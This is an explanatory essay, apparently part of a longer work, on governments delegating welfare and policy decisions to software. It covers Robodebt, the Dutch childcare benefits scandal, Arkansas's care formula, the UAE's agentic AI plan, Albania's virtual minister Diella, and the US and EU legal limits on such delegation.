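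### Trust in machines or distrust of politicians

Approval of AI in politics may mostly reflect dissatisfaction with politicians. Oscar Jonsson of IE University attributed the 2021 poll result to a long decline in belief in democracy and a feeling that politics was getting worse, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). In the same poll, Europeans chose ending corruption as the most important step towards restoring their belief in democracy.

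The national figures in IE University's poll give his explanation some support. Spaniards and Italians were the Europeans most in favour of giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, and they were also keener than average on having an AI decide their welfare payments. But they were no keener than average on having an AI decide on their mortgage (25 per cent of Spaniards and 22 per cent of Italians wanted this, against a European average of 25 per cent). Swedes showed the opposite pattern, with 31 per cent willing to trust an AI with a mortgage but most opposed to giving it seats in parliament. If a general liking for machines explained the answers, Spaniards and Italians should have preferred AI to bankers as well as to officials. This is only weak evidence, because the national samples are small.

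Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), however, reports that 58 per cent of Global Dialogues participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* adds that only about 34 per cent trusted AI companies. The gap in trust between chatbots and companies is odd, since the companies decide how the chatbots behave. People thinking of a helpful assistant on their phone might answer differently if asked about giving political power to the firm that trained it.

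Distrust of politicians doesn't necessarily lead to support for AI either. In the wind power experiment, people who trusted politicians less gave lower ratings across both versions, including the one with AI. Officials had the final say in both, so this does not show what distrustful people would think of a machine that replaced officials. To find out, researchers could offer people several replacements for some of their members of parliament, such as an AI system, a panel of judges and a group of citizens chosen by lot. If all of them were about equally popular, the approval would have little to do with AI, and a government could respond by dealing with corruption.

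## What governments have handed to software

Governments already use software to decide who gets money or care, and they have not waited for public approval to do so. But as of late November 2026, no government is known to have let a machine define the general welfare. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025, but its field is public procurement. The United Arab Emirates has come closest, with AI systems that advise its Cabinet on the social and economic effects of proposals. Elsewhere, software mostly carries out aims that people have set. In three welfare programmes, however, officials partly decided whose welfare counts while setting up a calculation, and the public found out only after people had been hurt.

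### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax office pays working parents money towards childcare in advance and reclaims any overpayment. For several years it used a computer model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, report that dual nationality and foreign-sounding names counted as risk factors. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax office had discriminated by using nationality in this way.

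The model learned from past cases, so it can fairly be called AI, but it did not determine what parents had to repay. Tax officials read the law as requiring parents to return the whole benefit if they could not account for part of their costs. A mother who had received €10,000 and could document all but €500 of her spending might owe all of it. The country's highest court for such disputes accepted that reading until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies at once and treated their customers as suspects. If the tax office had reclaimed only the undocumented amounts, the same risk scores would have led to far less harm.

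Ramos and Stojmenova Duh say that roughly 35,000 families were wrongly accused and more than 2,000 children went into state care. The second figure does not show how many of those children would have stayed at home if the tax office had not pursued their parents. They date the accusations to 2021, but most came years earlier. Parents' lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament uncovered what had happened. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed legislators and judges as well as the tax office. The government, which had already promised €30,000 to each wronged parent, resigned the next month.

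Parliament had passed the benefits law, but it had never voted on whether foreign nationals should face more suspicion than other parents. Even if the risk factor improved predictions, honest parents without a Dutch passport would have faced more investigations because of other people's mistakes. Accuracy alone cannot justify that choice about how to share the burden.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts using arithmetic, without AI. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Department of Human Services developed it to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. Software compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records, going back to 2010–11. When the figures differed and a person could not produce old payslips, the department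 used "income averaging", which spreads a year's pay evenly over its 26 fortnights. But the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a man works for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, and that his benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight. (These figures are invented.)

| Per fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | On benefits (13 fortnights) |
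|---|---|---|
| What he earned | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumed | A$500 | A$500 |
| Supposed overpayment | None, since he was not claiming | A$200 |

He reported his earnings correctly and owes nothing, but averaging gives him a debt of A$2,600. The same could happen to other people whose pay varied while they were claiming. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that recipients of two benefits, Newstart and Youth Allowance, made up 75 per cent of the people affected, and that between 20 and 40 per cent of people on those benefits had earnings while receiving them.

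The parliamentary report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

The errors were not hard to find. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). People could appeal to a tribunal, which rejected income averaging in many decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But a successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt, and the department kept sending the same letter to other people. The government did not stop relying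 on averaging alone until November 2019, the month the Federal Court ruled against it, and it promised refunds the following year.

Any system for recovering debts will sometimes bill people who owe nothing and miss people who do owe. Officials can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Robodebt put most of the burden of error on recipients, who had to disprove a debt with payslips that might be five years old. The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote that "people were traumatised on the off chance they might owe money" (quoted in Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*). Nobody asked Parliament to vote on how many false debts it would accept for each real one.

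### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled people who qualify for a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgment to set the weekly hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information* explains that federal officials approved a new programme, ARChoices, on the understanding that the state would use "an objective tool" instead. Like Robodebt, the tool applied fixed rules and did not learn from data. It put people into groups based on their diagnosis and their answers to questions about their needs, and the group determined how many hours they could get.

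More than 7,000 people were in the programme. Seven of them, who had been getting between 40 and 56 hours of care a week, sued after losing an average of 43 per cent of those hours, although their conditions had not improved. Their lawyers said in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017) that the seven had sat in their own waste, gone without meals and risked falls. This is one side's account, and the 43 per cent figure applies only to these seven people, who had started with the most hours.

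The tool also had a reasonable purpose. Two nurses might give different hours to two people with the same needs, and neither patient could easily tell why. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that when the state was looking for a replacement, a federal official wrote that her agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". A formula treats people with the same needs the same way only if it counts the features that determine those needs.

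The patients won in court mainly because the state had not announced the change properly. In 2016 a federal judge found that it had not given them adequate notice. In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the formula until it had gone through the public rulemaking process. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018) reports that a legislative panel cleared the formula three days later, and the department adopted an emergency rule that let it keep using the formula. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court* reports that the state's Supreme Court sided with the department 5-2.

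So the state corrected its procedure but kept using the formula. None of these rulings settled how many hours a person who cannot get out of bed should get. Whoever assigned hours to each group had decided this for thousands of people before any legislator discussed it. A patient who appealed might show that an assessor had misrecorded one of her answers, but that would not change the hours assigned to her group.

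### What these failures can show

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh cite all three programmes as warnings about AI agents. Only the Dutch model learned from data, and in all three a rule that people had chosen caused much of the harm. A modern language model that could read a man's payslips might have caught Robodebt's mistake, but it might equally have written him a more convincing letter demanding the money. The cases are weak evidence about how well today's AI would judge a claim, but good evidence that institutions with a cheap and consistent way of making decisions apply it to everyone at once and are slow to give it up when it goes wrong.

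The Arkansas and Robodebt cases also show how a mandate can widen. In 2013 Arkansas began using its assessment software, but only to decide who was eligible for care. Three years later it combined the same assessments with the new formula to decide how much care people got. Robodebt began as a pilot, and later budgets expanded it. At each stage officials could point to the existing arrangement, so they never had to justify the larger delegation from scratch.

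Three disasters can't show how often such programmes fail, because governments hold inquiries into systems that ruin people's lives, not into ones that pay the right amount. A fair estimate would need a list of all the automated programmes and the error rates of the officials they replaced, who also wrongly refused people. The cases also don't show that a better system would fail. If Australia had used actual fortnightly earnings and waived any debt it could not prove, the software might have done no harm. But somebody would still have had to choose those rules and check that the department followed them.

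### Half a government in two years

The most ambitious plan so far comes from the United Arab Emirates. On 23 April 2026, its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that within two years half of government sectors, services and operations would run on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little human help. The official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the government's reasons as lower costs, higher productivity and faster services. It refers to "autonomous execution and decision-making" and says ministers will be assessed partly on how quickly they adopt the technology. The plan has the Cabinet's authority, but the Emirates have no elected parliament that could reject it.

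Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless, partly because an agent's mistake can affect thousands of people before anyone notices. They also expect that nobody will be able to trace a decision through a long chain of automated steps, and that citizens will have to prove their innocence to a machine. They call speed of adoption "a vendor's metric". An OECD monitor that tracks harm from AI was more cautious. Its *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026) classes the plan as a hazard because harm was plausible but none had yet been reported.

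The government's launches since then have been more modest than the announcement. The first four federal agents, launched in May, covered procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. They mostly help staff do their existing jobs, according to Dubai Protocol Department's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026). WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) reports that working examples elsewhere by the end of October included automatic licence renewals in Abu Dhabi, a trade licence renewed by an agent in Ajman, and electricity and water connections in Dubai. These belong to individual emirates, so they are little evidence of progress towards the federal target.

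The government has also announced safeguards that address some of the critics' points. A design guide from August tells departments to get a customer's approval before an agent acts, let people object or make corrections, and pass unusual cases to an employee (Khaleej Times, *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI*, 2026). Every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions for people and other AI systems to audit. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, said in October that officials had mapped all government services and judged about 30 per cent too risky for AI. He added that no agent may make decisions that could affect a person's livelihood (Khaleej Times, *'No $ sign on human life'*, 2026).

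Strictly applied, that last rule would have barred all three welfare programmes. How much it covers depends on what "livelihood" means. A shopkeeper cannot trade without a licence, and a firm that an agent picks out for a tax audit may lose business even if an official signs the final bill. Someone also had to decide how much risk was too much for the excluded 30 per cent, and whether to measure a mistake by its harm to the state or to the person affected. Nearly everything known about these safeguards comes from ministers and state media, whose accounts are good evidence of what the government intends but not of how the agents behave.

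In September the plan extended to the Cabinet's own work. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026) describes a Cabinet AI Advisor of 32 specialised systems. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each proposal, relate the proposal to national priorities and recommend what to do. The Cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions. A week later Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who oversees the project, said that the government would use agents "to shape policies and decisions" (WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026)). This is a wider purpose than faster services, the main aim of the April announcement.

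Suppose ministers are considering a new port that would raise incomes but destroy a fishing village. If the AI advisers report each effect separately, ministers have to weigh the incomes against the village themselves. If the advisers recommend building the port, the system has already weighed the two, and ministers may not know what weights it used. The Emirates' citizens are even less likely to know, because the design keeps Cabinet matters confidential, so the arrangement would fall well short of Lazar's publicity requirement.

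Formally, this is still advice. WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) quotes one expert who stressed that it would not replace ministers' judgment or accountability. Whether that stays true will depend on how much time ministers spend disagreeing with its advice. The strategy the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims to at least halve the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). A minister whose performance assessment depends on quick adoption has little reason to send a recommendation back.

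### Fifty thousand opinions about water

Britain has used AI on a much narrower task. In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing how England and Wales regulate their water companies, asked the public for evidence and received over 50,000 responses between 27 February and 23 April. A government tool called Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). The government thinks using the tool widely could save 75,000 days of work a year.

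An evaluation compared Consult's labels with those of human reviewers, using a measure called the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer also gave, and recall is the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found. A perfect match scores 1. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, while human reviewers scored 0.74 against each other. On another measure, reported in Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements*, the tool agreed with two groups of experts 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time.

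These are good results for a tool that sorts text, and officials had the final say over what it produced. But if two groups of experts agree only 55 per cent of the time, there is no single correct way to sort the responses. A woman who writes that her children fell ill after swimming in a polluted river might appear under health, the environment or company profits. If the tool puts enough responses like hers under "environment", a minister may conclude that the public is worried about wildlife rather than children's health.

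The scores can also stay high when rare opinions are lost. If the evaluation pooled all the labels, a theme that appeared in 50 of 50,000 responses could disappear with almost no effect on the F1 score, even if those 50 people were the only ones who had noticed a serious problem. Twenty-two hours for 50,000 responses is about a second and a half each, so the experts could not have read them all to look for missing themes and must have checked the themes or a sample.

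Sorting opinions is part of measuring what people want, and it shapes the definition of the public interest whenever the categories determine what a decision-maker sees. This was true when civil servants sorted responses by hand with coloured pens, but software can now apply one set of categories to every consultation a government holds, and staff may stop reading the originals. Stokel-Walker argues that once officials use such tools for consequential decisions, the method of filtering becomes part of the decision. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told him that people still need to check the themes and that officials should disclose when they use AI. Stokel-Walker also warns that campaigners or foreign states could flood a consultation with machine-written replies, which would make a count of opinions meaningless however well the tool sorted them.

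Outsiders could easily test Consult's effect on the water review if they had the responses and the labels. They could sort the same responses under different headings and see whether the public seemed to want something else. When a member of parliament asked about publishing the submissions, a minister replied that this was a matter for the Commission, according to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission*.

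## What courts have said about who may decide

In the Emirates and in Britain, people formally made the decisions, with advice from software. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, went further and announced a software cabinet minister called Diella. The opposition took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which had never considered a case about AI.

### Albania's virtual minister

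Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians obtain official documents. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Rama presented it as a minister on 11 September. Imeri (2025) pointed out in *Albania's Diella* that he meant a minister that was an AI, not a person in charge of AI policy. Dawn reports that he promised it would take every decision on public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts, and make the tenders "100 per cent corruption-free".

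The legal documents provided for much less. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree on 12 September and the cabinet by a second decree on 15 September. Both decrees made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The list of ministers did not include Diella (DW, *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister*, 2025). On 18 September, Rama used part of his time in parliament to play a video in which an avatar in traditional dress said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members walked out. The newspaper *Dawn* could not tell who had written the speech.

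A month after the launch, DW found no evidence that Diella decided anything. The government had published nothing about its training data, its code or the people supervising it, and an information technology specialist, Besmir Semanaj, called it "just a chatbot". The Constitutional Court later described it as an instrument for processing data in public tenders more quickly, to prevent illegal conduct. That is a larger role than answering questions on a website, but it falls short of awarding contracts. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up in court* reports corruption investigations involving its creators. Whatever their outcome, the people who build and maintain such software can still be bribed.

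Even a tender system that worked as Rama promised would play only a small part in defining the general welfare. Suppose two firms bid to build a school, and the more expensive one would build it better and hire local people. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give quality and local jobs against price. Diella could apply weights that officials had set, but if it set them itself, it would be making the same kind of choice as a committee that picks a severity weight.

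### What the Albanian court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the court to strike down the relevant parts of both decrees. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry, given the prime minister a responsibility not found in the constitution or any law, and bypassed the rules on who can be a minister. The court considered the case on the documents on 26 May 2026, rejected it by a majority on 8 October and published its reasons on 9 November.

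The majority never reached the question of whether Albania may have an AI minister. The court's own notice, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reprints, considers three powers that the constitution gives the court and finds that none of them fits:

1. The court can review general rules made by public bodies. The decrees addressed one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rule.
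2. It can settle disputes between institutions over their powers. The 39 members were not a party to any such dispute, and the decrees had not directly taken away a power of theirs.
3. It can review whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office. Despite the wording of the decrees, Diella did not hold one.

The third answer is that the rules on who can be a minister do not apply to Diella. The judgment, quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), describes Diella as an AI program without a body that represents no real person, has no rights of its own and cannot act independently. Under the judgment, Diella isn't a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility for what it does.

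The opposition had complained that the government was calling something a minister that could not be one. The majority agreed that Diella was not a minister, and for that reason found no appointment to review. ATV's *Пропао покушај разрјешења албанске АИ министарке* correctly stresses that the court did not confirm that the arrangement was constitutional. But the decrees stand, and Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) reports that Diella stays in place.

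More generally, the court said that AI cannot change the constitutional order of public powers, and that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace such a power. Radio Nacional (2026) lists the conditions the court attached to official use of AI. The use must have a clear and foreseeable legal basis, people must supervise the system, and officials must protect personal data, prevent discrimination and be able to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with it. The official or body to whom the law gives the power remains responsible and cannot use technology as an excuse to avoid that responsibility.

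Those statements could matter more than the result. If an Albanian official let Diella choose the winner of a tender and signed without reviewing the choice, a losing firm could cite the judgment to argue that the official had failed to use a power that was hers alone. That would make what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering harder, at least in court. It is less certain how far the statements would bind a later court, since the majority did not need them to dismiss the case.

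According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down. They thought the court should have decided the substance of the case, because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They held that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised and was not only a matter of politics or image.

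A third judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had said too much. In his view, it was enough that the decrees addressed one person. The 39 members had not asked for a ruling on a dispute between institutions or on anyone's eligibility, and he worried that ruling on both might make it harder for someone to bring those questions later. That could matter in practice if Diella ever started awarding contracts, because its opponents would want a judge who was free to consider the matter afresh.

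The majority and the dissenters disagreed about what the court could review, but neither side thought that software could hold a minister's powers. The majority said that using a tool cannot transfer a public power. It did not have to say whether parliament could transfer one by passing a law, and the dissenters left that question open too.

### The "general Welfare" in American law

American courts have said more about who may define the general welfare, because the US Constitution uses the phrase. It gives Congress the power to collect taxes to "provide for the common Defence and general Welfare of the United States". These words concern taxing and spending, and do not let Congress pass whatever laws it thinks would do people good. Politicians disagreed for a long time about how much spending they allowed.

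In *Helvering v. Davis* (1937), the Supreme Court upheld the new Social Security pensions. A shareholder in a Boston electricity company had sued to stop it paying the tax that accompanied them, arguing that pensions were not Congress's business. Justice Benjamin Cardozo accepted that a line must be drawn between the general welfare and the welfare of particular people, and that opinions differ over a wide middle ground. He held that the choice within that middle ground belongs to Congress, not judges, unless it is clearly wrong and "a display of arbitrary power". He added that the idea of the general welfare can change, since needs that were once local can become national.

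Cardozo added that "the concept of welfare or the opposite is shaped by Congress, not the states". He wrote that Congress "did not improvise a judgment", since a presidential committee had studied poverty in old age with help from an advisory council, and both houses had held hearings. Experts supplied facts and options, and elected members decided that pensions for the old were worth taxing the young.

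*South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) shows how little the courts now check that decision. Congress had passed a law withholding 5 per cent of federal highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota let nineteen-year-olds buy weak beer. The Supreme Court upheld the law 7–2. It listed several limits on conditional spending, starting with the requirement that the spending serve the general welfare. But it said that courts should defer substantially to Congress on whether spending meets that requirement, and noted that judges had come to doubt whether they could enforce it at all.

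So in the United States an elected legislature has the power to define the general welfare for federal spending, with almost no control by the courts. Neither case decided whether Congress may give that power away. Both concerned choices that Congress had made itself, and Cardozo deferred to Congress because it had used its judgment. That reason would not support deferring to an AI system's definition if Congress had never formed a judgment about what the general welfare was.

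### What Congress can hand over

Congress routinely delegates decisions because it cannot set every pension payment or safety standard by statute. The Supreme Court allows this if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever makes the decision. The test dates from 1928, and the Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. One of them let the president approve codes of "fair competition", often drafted by trade associations, for almost any industry.

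The most recent major case is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet companies, to make sure people in poor and remote places could get basic services. Companies pay into a fund, and every quarter the FCC sets the share of revenue they owe. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, argued that this amounted to letting an agency set a tax.

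The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the limits of its authority, and that this statute did both. The statute named the beneficiaries, including rural households, people on low incomes, schools and libraries. It also required the money to be "sufficient" for the programme, which Kagan read as setting a maximum as well as a minimum.

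The statute even let the FCC define part of the goal, by establishing from time to time what level of service counts as "universal service". But Congress told the FCC what to consider, including whether a service is essential to education, public health or safety and whether most households already buy it. An agency may therefore fill in a goal that Congress has outlined, much as NICE sets severity weights within aims that others set.

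The second part of the case concerned the private non-profit corporation that the FCC uses to run the fund and to estimate each quarter what the programme will cost. The Court held that a private body may assist an agency as long as it remains subordinate and the agency keeps the authority to decide. Under the FCC's rules, the corporation's estimates count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, which is close to the decision subject to veto described earlier for AI systems. The Court still treated the FCC as the body that decided because it could reject or change the figures, so an official's power to say no may satisfy the law even if she rarely uses it.

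The three dissenters thought Congress had given away its power to tax, because it had set neither a rate nor a cap. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority, wrote separately that he worried about delegation to independent agencies, because no elected official answers for what they do. Both concerns would count against an AI system that nobody in government could overrule.

### A statute that told a machine to define welfare

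Suppose Congress passed a law with one operative sentence, telling an AI system to "define and promote the general welfare" and making its decisions final. No American court has ruled on anything like it, but judging from these cases and a few others, the law would very probably fail for several independent reasons.

The first is that the sentence contains no intelligible principle. The Court has accepted phrases almost as vague, including "public interest", but it interpreted them within a particular field, such as the licensing of radio stations. "The general welfare" covers everything a government might do. Letting the machine "define" it would also leave the machine to supply the policy that Congress is supposed to supply. The closest precedent is the Court's 1935 decision striking down the law on codes of fair competition, and even that law stated a goal.

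A second obstacle is the Constitution's rule on appointments. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law must be an officer appointed as the Constitution requires. Officers take an oath, and superiors can usually dismiss them. A court would almost certainly hold that software cannot be an officer, just as the Albanian dissenters concluded that it cannot be a minister. If the model belonged to a private firm, a third obstacle would be the rule that private bodies may help an agency but not replace it, though that rule might not apply to a model the government owned.

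The General Welfare Clause lets Congress tax and spend, so a ban imposed by an AI system to promote welfare would need to be authorized by another of Congress's powers.

A more careful statute could avoid most of this. Congress might tell the health secretary to set a severity weight between 1 and 2, list what she must consider, and require her to consult an AI system first. Congress would then have set the policy and its limits, and an officer would make the decision with the AI system's advice. Under general administrative law, the secretary would also have to explain her reasoning, and a judge could set her choice aside if the only reason she gave was the AI system's recommendation. She could lawfully adopt the recommended figure every time, as long as she gave proper reasons of her own.

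American law therefore probably bars a machine from being the body that decides, but is less strict about its influence on the officials who do. A judge would find it hard to detect that an official had stopped thinking for herself. Congress could also ask a model for a complete definition of the general welfare and pass it unchanged as a statute, which would be an ordinary law as far as delegation is concerned.

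### Fraud scores that nobody could check

European courts have considered the problem from the perspective of the people affected. In February 2020 the district court of The Hague ruled on SyRI (System Risk Indication), which Dutch authorities used to look for fraud in benefits and taxes. SyRI linked different public bodies' files on matters such as work, housing, debts and benefits, and flagged people for possible investigation. It was separate from the model behind the childcare benefits scandal. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued the state over SyRI.

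The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that a government may use new technology for it. But it held that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because it did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. The main problem was secrecy. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, saying that fraudsters would adapt to them. It told the judges that the model was simple, and they replied that they could not check this. The law also did not require officials to tell people that the system had flagged them, so few could object.

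The judges also noted that the authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods. A system used only in such places will find fraud only there, and the judges could not rule out that SyRI linked people to fraud because of their income or background.

This is close to a legally enforceable version of Lazar's publicity requirement. The court held it was enough that nobody outside the government could tell whether SyRI was inaccurate or biased, and did not find that it was either. The ruling would be much less useful against a fully transparent system. A ministry could publish its risk indicators and notify everyone it flagged, but still have chosen, without asking anyone, to put the burden of suspicion on people who claim benefits.

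### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

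In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. SCHUFA gave people scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The court considered how much the bank in fact relied on the score, and so gave more weight to influence than the American rule on private bodies does.

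The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits and services such as health care. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee such a system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Albania, as a candidate for EU membership, is not yet bound by any of these duties.

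Both laws protect individuals about whom a system makes a decision, which leaves a gap when a system sets a rule defining the general welfare. This too is an inference, since no court has considered the point. If a health service used software to refuse a named patient a medicine, Article 22 would probably apply. If a machine set the severity weight at 1.2 for the whole country, it would be making a rule without deciding about the patient or using her data, and a doctor or an official would later apply that rule to her by hand. The AI Act's category for benefits is also about judging whether particular people qualify. The decision with the widest effect may be the one these laws cover least, and whether a machine could take it would depend on each country's constitution.

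### If the constitution changed

All these rulings depend on texts that people can rewrite. Albania's parliament can amend the constitution by a two-thirds majority, and an amendment allowing non-human ministers would remove the dissenters' legal premise. An amendment to the US Constitution could likewise remove the rule against delegation. Such changes would make an AI system's authority lawful without improving its judgment or making it easier to hold to account.

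Constitutions have authorised much worse things. The American constitution required states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and courts enforced that clause until the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in 1865. The returns were legal, but nobody had a moral right to carry them out. An illegal act is not necessarily wrong, either. If it would be right to let a machine set a severity weight for five years, the Albanian and American rules on office-holding would not make it wrong, although a government would still need a good reason to break its own law instead of changing it.

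The judges' reasons can matter even where their conclusions do not. The Albanian dissenters thought a minister must be someone who can bear responsibility, and the judges in The Hague thought people must be able to check what the state does to them. Neither reason depends on the country, and philosophers had defended both without citing a constitution. When several courts make similar demands, that is some evidence that the demands are sensible, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because European and American judges share a legal tradition that developed when only people could govern.

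Some constitutions try to put certain principles beyond amendment. Germany's Basic Law forbids any change to the principle that all state authority comes from the people, exercised through elections, votes and the institutions of government. India's Supreme Court has held since 1973 that parliament cannot remove the constitution's basic structure by amendment. A German court would probably strike down an amendment that gave a machine permanent final authority over the general welfare. But the Basic Law also provides for its own replacement by a constitution that the German people freely adopt. If they adopted one that gave a machine this authority, no earlier law could settle whether they had the right to do so, and they would need an argument like Locke's about what powers a people can hand over.
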